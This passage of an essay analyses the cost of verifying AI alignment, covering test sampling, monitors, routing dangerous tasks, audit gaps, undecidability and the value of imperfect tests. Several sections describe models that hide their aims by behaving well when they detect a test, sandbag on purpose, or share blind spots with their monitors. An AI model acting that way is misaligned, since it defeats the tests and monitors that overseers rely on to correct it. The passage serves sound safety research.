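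In Wang's setting, an auditor who can choose which levels of confidence to sample can concentrate on the informative ones, which reduces the uncertainty to about √(ε ÷ *m*). Estimation then takes about 1 ÷ ε answers, as detection does. In the example with an error rate of 0.1%, that means about 1,000 answers instead of a million. Wang tried this on three language models, and the estimates improved about as quickly as the theory predicted. However, he notes that no current evaluation framework supports the method at scale.

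A developer can claim less reliability for its model and put other protections around it. British guidelines for nuclear power took this approach. Whatever the evidence, assessors could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plant designers who needed greater safety had to get it from separate mechanisms.

Testing a model and its monitor separately could cost far less than testing them together. Suppose the model causes harm only if it misbehaves and the monitor misses it. At $2 a trial, showing that each fails less than once in 10,000 trials costs $120,000 in total. If their failures are independent, harm occurs less than once in 100 million tasks. Testing that claim directly would cost $600 million.

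But independence is as hard to establish as the final claim. Butler and Finelli considered a system in which three versions of a program vote on each output and each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently and run once a second, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If they tend to fail together, the chance could be as high as about 1 in 100. In an experiment they describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Difficult cases tend to be difficult for everyone, and a monitor built from the same kind of model as the agent it watches may well fail on the same cases as the agent.

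A claim can also cover a shorter period. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could have less demanding requirements early in their working lives, and Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot schemes and regulations that change as evidence arrives. A developer could release a model to a few users and expand its use as it runs longer without failure. Including real use in the test solves the problem of realism, but it is suitable only where society can tolerate the first failure.

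### Saving the expensive checks for dangerous tasks

A developer can also set a different standard for different tasks. The forum post *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (2026) challenges the usual assumption that a company pays for safety on every action its AI takes. If a fraction *f* of actions need special treatment that makes them *k* times as expensive, then

extra cost = *f* × (*k* − 1)

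Making 0.1% of actions a hundred times as expensive adds about 10% to the total cost. The extra money could pay for closer monitoring, or for a separate model that its developer had vetted more heavily or designed to be more transparent. A rival that skipped these measures would have a much smaller price advantage than the hundredfold figure suggests.

The post describes two ways to separate out the dangerous tasks. One is to recognise them, since developing a frontier model or moving a major company's database is plainly more critical than moving a small local one. The other is to design the work so that few tasks are dangerous, much as a company lets a few trusted employees use its bank account and makes everyone else send them requests. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini similarly advised engineers to put safety-critical functions in separate, simple subsystems that are easier to evaluate.

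The extra cost depends heavily on the share of dangerous tasks. If it is 1% instead of 0.1%, the extra cost is 99%, and at 5% it is 495%. The post's author concedes that risk might be spread too widely for this approach to work, but doubts it. A commenter objected that the "top n%" of tasks is undefined, because it could refer to a request's risk or the model's capability. The author replied that it meant tasks where reliability matters most, such as work on a live database, especially one for a nuclear weapons programme. This clarifies the idea but does not provide a rule for sorting millions of tasks.

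Concentration also saves less on verification than on monitoring. Monitoring costs money with each action, so a developer that monitors fewer actions pays less. Testing a model costs the same however much people use it afterwards. If the special model needs $6 million of tests and does a million dangerous tasks a year, the tests add $6 to each task in the first year. Spread over a billion ordinary tasks, the same tests would add less than a cent to each. Concentration does let the developer accept weaker evidence about the model that does everything else.

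That is reasonable only if dangerous tasks reliably reach the special model. Suppose the ordinary model causes serious harm in 1 in 1,000 dangerous tasks, and the special model in 1 in 1,000,000. If the sorting system mistakenly sends 5% of dangerous tasks to the ordinary model, the overall rate is about 1 in 20,000, roughly fifty times the special model's rate. The developer therefore has to verify the sorting system too. By the rule of three, showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous tasks would take about 3,000 tasks already known to be dangerous, all sorted correctly.

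## When a method is safe but nobody can confirm it

Verifying a stronger claim costs more, but the extra spending usually gives the developer more confidence. It doesn't if a misaligned model would pass every test the developer knows how to run. In that case, a training method could produce aligned models at no extra cost, and nobody would be able to confirm that they were aligned.

### Two models with the same record

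Suppose a developer has two models, one aligned and one with aims of its own. The second has learned that developers retrain models that misbehave in tests, so it behaves well whenever it might be under test. Both models pass every test with similar answers, so anyone who judges them by their results has to give both the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

More tests of the same kind do not help. A test result changes the odds that a model is aligned only if aligned and misaligned models pass at different rates. If both kinds always pass, a developer that starts out 90% sure its model is aligned is still 90% sure after the model passes a million tests.

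Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behaviour can verify only some claims about a model. It can show that a model has an ability, such as breaking into a computer, and put bounds on how biased it is. But it cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hid one during the tests would produce the same results as a model that never had one.

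Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal version with three assumptions:

- Testers see only a finite set of interactions.
- Models can act on clues about whether they are being tested.
- At least two possible models behave alike in every tested situation and differently elsewhere.

Both models are equally likely to produce any given set of test results, so nobody can tell from the results which model produced them.

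Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with agents that cross a grid containing lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, guardrails surround the bridge, but in real use they are present only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava. Another relies on the guardrails and fails without them. A third minimizes its steps, so it risks a shortcut through the lava when it detects few guardrails. All three would cross safely in every test. The second agent isn't deceptive, so a clean test record is compatible with incompetence as well as bad aims.

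The argument depends most on the third assumption, which simply supposes that a perfect mimic exists. To show that something like one can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model that complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled a test, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such models. A real misaligned model might occasionally fail a test, in which case a clean record is some evidence of alignment. Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioural tests are informative and claims only that they cannot single out an aligned model under these assumptions.

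More realistic tests would narrow the problem, because a model can treat tests and real use differently only if it can tell them apart. Suppose a model sees equal numbers of tests and real tasks, and can guess which is which correctly at most 55% of the time. Its chance of taking any particular action can then differ by at most 10 percentage points between tests and real tasks. A model that never misbehaves in tests therefore can't misbehave in every real task, but it could still misbehave in one in ten, which is far too often if the misbehaviour is catastrophic.

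### The audit gap

Evidence from inside a model might distinguish an aligned model from one that mimics alignment, but outside verifiers often cannot get it. Seth and Sankarapu define the audit gap as the difference between the access assumed by a rule's evidence requirements and the access independent verifiers can get. Their scale of access starts with prompting a model and reading its replies, then adds the developer's documents, then partial and finally full access to the model's internals. If a rule assumes partial access to the internals but verifiers can only send prompts, the gap is the distance between those two levels.

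They applied this scale to 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and discussed seven in detail. All seven had a gap for at least some of their claims. The gap was severe for California's SB 53, because verifying its claims about catastrophic risk requires access that verifiers do not yet widely have. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing scheme, did best because many of its claims can be established from behaviour.

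These ratings depend heavily on judgement. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text, and they had to infer what access each one presumes. They also distinguish complying with a law from doing something an outsider could confirm. A Californian developer could comply fully with SB 53 by publishing the required documents, even if nobody outside the company could check the claims in them.

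Seth and Sankarapu argue that better tests would not be enough for AI. Regulators approve aircraft and medical devices based partly on tests, but engineers understand how those products fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which they operate. Neither is yet true of the most advanced AI systems.

Seth and Sankarapu want verifiers to be able to look inside models. They cite an experiment in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They would combine probes with two other kinds of evidence: whether disabling particular components stops the safe behaviour, and whether those components appeared during safety training. Verifiers would work inside a secure computing environment that kept the model secret. They think probes and smaller versions of the disabling test are already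 practical for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but the full set of checks is not yet feasible for models with more than 405 billion.

Even with better access, auditors may not get a clear answer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to hide their abilities by doing badly on purpose, and another team tried to identify them. The auditors classified one model in five correctly, and two in five when they were also allowed to train the models. Harmless quirks caused false alarms. Probes showed promise, but the auditors found the results hard to interpret and calibrate, and so hard to trust. Anthropic had a better result with an easier target, reporting in January 2026 that its audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly.

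Seth and Sankarapu concede that evidence from inside a model could be as fragile as evidence from its behaviour. They recommend that, if verifiers cannot reliably reproduce the internal evidence, governments ask developers to support narrower claims. That seems right, since developers who are required to supply impossible proof will mostly produce paperwork.

### What no general procedure can check

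Even with complete access, not every system could be checked. Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* collects mathematical results on the limits of verification. The broadest is Rice's theorem of 1953. It shows that if some programs have a certain property of behavior and others lack it, no procedure can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether the program has that property.

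Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain why no verifier can always determine correctly whether a program is aligned. Suppose someone has written such a verifier. An adversary can then write a program that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the program's own code. The program misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned", so the verifier is wrong either way.

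Rice's theorem applies, strictly, only to programs with unlimited memory. Agarwal (2026) points out in *No Certificate for Alignment* that it does not cover current language models, which can read only a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision. For these models, the obstacle is time. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe this means that any method that always works will, in the worst cases, take time that grows faster than any fixed power of the network's size. Großmann also cites a 2026 proof that checking simple properties is harder still for an idealised version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

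Agarwal concludes that a checker cannot be sound (never passing a misaligned system), complete (never rejecting an aligned one) and fast all at once. In a toy example, each system has a threshold between 0 and 1, answers "yes" to any number above it and "no" to the rest, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. A tester tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but both answer "yes" every time. A sound checker therefore has to reject any system that always answers "yes", which includes every aligned one.

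A tester who knew the limit was 0.05 could settle almost every case by asking about that one number. Agarwal's proof rules this out by placing the limit wherever the tester's questions leave the widest gap. Real alignment testing may be hard for a similar reason, because nobody knows which situation would bring out a hidden aim.

Agarwal also trained a tiny network to keep its output above a set level across a region of inputs, then applied a fast, sound checker. The checker could verify up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive once the area reached 64%. The network was only 95% accurate, so part of the remainder may have been unsafe. The experiment therefore shows how a sound checker becomes inconclusive as the area grows, but not how many safe systems it would reject.

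A developer can still have two of the three properties. If it gives up speed, it can use exact solvers to check small networks completely. If it gives up completeness, it can certify the system for a limited range of inputs, such as those it expects in use. If it gives up soundness, it accepts some chance of passing a misaligned system, as every current alignment evaluation does. Agarwal notes that this chance is hard to estimate because nobody has a set of models whose true alignment is known.

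### Why a worst case is not every case

None of these results shows that any particular system is impossible to check. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless. NP-complete problems can have easy instances, and airlines routinely find workable crew schedules even though scheduling is NP-complete in general. Großmann says that these are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

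The proof that Melo and colleagues describe depends on a program built to defeat one particular verifier. Nothing in ordinary training favors such a program, but a developer that trains a model against its own checker may be teaching the model to evade that checker.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that an exhaustive search could in principle settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though the search might be too long to finish. Chess, for example, has a finite number of positions, about 10<sup>44</sup>, so a perfect move always exists, but no computer could examine them all to find it. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the problem becomes undecidable again if a certificate must cover every possible finite system, or whatever a self-modifying system turns into next.

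A developer needs a certificate only for the system it wants to release, not for every possible system. The result about self-modification is more relevant, because it means no general method can guarantee in advance that a certified system will still be safe after it changes itself. The developer would have to check each new version or allow only changes already known to be harmless.

These theorems therefore can't justify listing a particular model as uncheckable in an account of the alignment tax. Doing so requires evidence about the model itself, such as tests that failed to expose planted aims in similar models. A model may also be uncheckable in practice even if no relevant theorem exists.

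### Systems built from proved parts

Melo and colleagues think developers can get around the limits by building systems that are easy to prove things about. A developer would start with parts that have a proved property and combine them only in ways proved to preserve it, so everything built this way would have the property too. For example, one layer of a simple neural network finishes its calculation in a fixed number of steps, so a stack of a hundred layers also finishes.

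If a network always finishes, someone could in principle check its output for every possible input. But an input of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible values, which is too many to check. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the outputs with a second program, the judge, which replaces any output it rejects with a harmless default. Every output of the system then meets the judge's standard, whatever the network's objective.

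This makes the outputs acceptable without making the network aligned in Christiano's sense, which concerns what a system is trying to do. It also requires somebody to write a judge that recognises every unacceptable output, which Melo and colleagues admit is the main difficulty. AI agents also work in loops and may never produce a final output for the judge to examine. Stopping the agent after a set number of steps would fix this but would also cut off long jobs.

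When parts are combined, safety is harder to preserve than stopping. *CAGE* (2026), a paper on certifying the actions of AI agents that use tools, proves that an action can pass two separate safety checks and still be unsafe. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent wants to make a $75 payment and the limit is $100. The first check allows for the amount being up to $10 too low, and the payment passes because $85 is under the limit. The second allows for the customer being in the wrong category, which would lower the limit to $80, and the payment passes because $75 is under that. If both errors occur, the agent pays $85 against a limit of $80.

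Großmann describes a similar problem with groups of agents. In one study he cites, teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethical criteria, although all of them used models trained to follow the same ethical principles. Nobody had established that the individual agents were fully aligned, so this evidence is only suggestive. A developer that relies on parts that have been proved safe will still have to prove that the combination is safe. Melo and colleagues leave applying their method to language models for future work, so it cannot yet replace testing those models.

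### What a test is worth

A developer that cannot get proof still has to decide whether to use its system. Suppose a new training method adds nothing to the cost of building a model, and the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the result is aligned. Using it would bring a gain of 100 if it is aligned and a loss of 2,000 if it is not. All these figures are invented. Without a test, the expected value of deploying it is

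0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110

The developer holds the model back because doing so is worth zero, while deploying it has a negative expected value. Deployment would be worthwhile only if the developer were more than 95.2% sure that the model was aligned.

If a test is available, the developer can deploy the model only if it passes. The expected value is then

0.9 × *a* × 100 − 0.1 × *b* × 2,000

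where *a* is the share of aligned systems that pass and *b* is the share of misaligned systems that pass. The developer can always ignore the test and hold the model back, so a test is never worth less than zero.

| Test | Aligned systems that pass | Misaligned systems that pass | Chance of alignment after a pass | Expected value of deploying after a pass | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
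| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90 | 90 |
| Imperfect | 95% | 20% | 97.7% | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| Uninformative | 95% | 95% | 90% | −104.5 | 0 |

The uninformative test is like the one in the opening example, where the developer could not distinguish an aligned model from a mimic. It might be elaborate and expensive, but it leaves the developer as sure as before, so the model stays unused. The narrow alignment tax is zero because the model cost nothing extra to build, yet the developer gets no benefit from it even though it is probably safe.

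The imperfect test is useful to the developer only if fewer than 42.75% of misaligned systems pass, and evaluation awareness can quickly raise the pass rate to that level. Suppose that some misaligned systems recognise the test and pass as often as aligned ones do, while the rest pass 20% of the time. The test becomes useless to the developer once about 30% of misaligned systems recognise it.

The decision also depends on whose losses count. If the developer would bear only 500 of the 2,000, deploying the untested model would be worth 40 to it, and it would have no selfish reason to wait for a test.

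### Waiting, limited use and a weaker system

For a developer without a useful test, waiting for one to be invented can be better than shelving the model. Suppose there is an even chance of a perfect test within a year, and that by then the gain from an aligned model will have fallen to 80. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 80 = 36.

The prospects for confirming that a method is safe depend on why there is no useful test. Catalini and colleagues distinguish between checks that cost more than they are worth, such as auditing every line of a huge AI-written program, and checks that are impossible on any budget, because the consequences take too long to appear or the work is too complex for existing technology to check. An expensive check may become worthwhile if prices fall, but an impossible one requires a new technique.

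The developer could instead use the model only where a hidden fault would do little harm. If this limits both the gain and the loss to 20, using the model is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16. The loss stays at 20 only if the restrictions hold, so the developer has to verify the restrictions instead of the model's aims. That is often easier, since staff can attack the restrictions to see whether they break. Seth and Sankarapu similarly argue that control measures limit risk whether or not the model is misaligned, as long as the measures work.

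The developer could also choose a weaker system that it can check, such as a smaller model with readable reasoning. Suppose this system would bring a gain of only 60 if aligned, but the developer could tell with certainty whether it was aligned. At the same 90% chance of alignment, the system is worth 54.

The table compares these choices with the 90 that the stronger model would be worth if a perfect test existed. "Gain missed" is how much of that 90 the developer gives up by holding back, waiting, limiting the use or choosing a weaker system. "Loss risked" is the expected harm from using a model that might be misaligned.

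| Choice | Expected value | Gain missed | Loss risked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy the stronger model untested | −110 | 0 | 200 |
| Never deploy it | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Wait a year for a test | 36 | 54 | 0 |
| Use it only where faults do little harm | 16 | 72 | 2 |
| Use the weaker, checkable system | 54 | 36 | 0 |

With these invented figures, the weaker system is the best choice, but waiting would be better if the weaker system's gain were below 40. A developer could also combine choices, for example by using the weaker system for most work while waiting for a test of the stronger one.

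### Three ways to record an unconfirmable system

An account of the alignment tax could treat such a system's tax as unlimited. *What is an alignment tax* describes the extreme case, "Max Tax", as an aligned system that would take forever to develop, need infinite computing power or be completely useless. The developer in the example has built a working system, but no amount of spending on the available tests would confirm that it is aligned. Calling the tax unlimited makes this clear and avoids the misleading figure of zero.

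However, an unlimited tax is the same whether the system could have earned 100 or 100 million. It also stays the same when a weaker system becomes available, although that greatly improves the developer's position. Whether a system counts as unconfirmable also depends on how confident the developer needs to be. Passing the imperfect test would raise the chance of alignment to 97.7%, which is enough for a developer that demands 95% but not for one that demands 99%.

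A second approach is to record the value forgone relative to the next best option. The developer forgoes 90 if the only alternative is to use nothing, and 36 if the weaker system is available. The infallible adviser in the earlier sorting rule would let the developer recover this value, which makes it a verification cost. The figure is finite, falls as tests or alternatives improve, and shows how much a perfect test would be worth.

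Its main weakness is that it depends on the developer's estimate that the model is 90% likely to be aligned, and nobody can check that estimate. If the true chance is 50%, the stronger model would be worth only 50 with a perfect test, less than the developer thinks.

The third approach is to record the residual risk, which is the risk that remains when the developer deploys the model. This is an expected loss of 200 for the untested model and about 46 if the model passes the imperfect test. A developer that deploys without testing has spent nothing on verification and forgone nothing, so only this entry would reveal the danger. But an unused model carries no residual risk, so this approach alone would make it look like a complete success. Like residual loss in the economics of agency, residual risk should be reported alongside the tax, not as part of it.

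The account should therefore record the value forgone if the developer holds the model back, the residual risk if it deploys the model, and both if it allows only limited use. "Unlimited" is more useful as a note that no available test meets the required standard than as a figure.

The value forgone and the residual risk can be added together, since both are measured in the same units. The total is useful for comparing options, but it can hide who bears the loss, much of which may fall on outsiders.

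An entry for residual risk also needs to specify which risks it covers. Three days after publishing its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic amended it to clarify that some passages were about failures similar to those it had already seen in that model, not all future alignment risks. An entry limited in that way would leave out the risk from a model that passes every test by hiding its aims.
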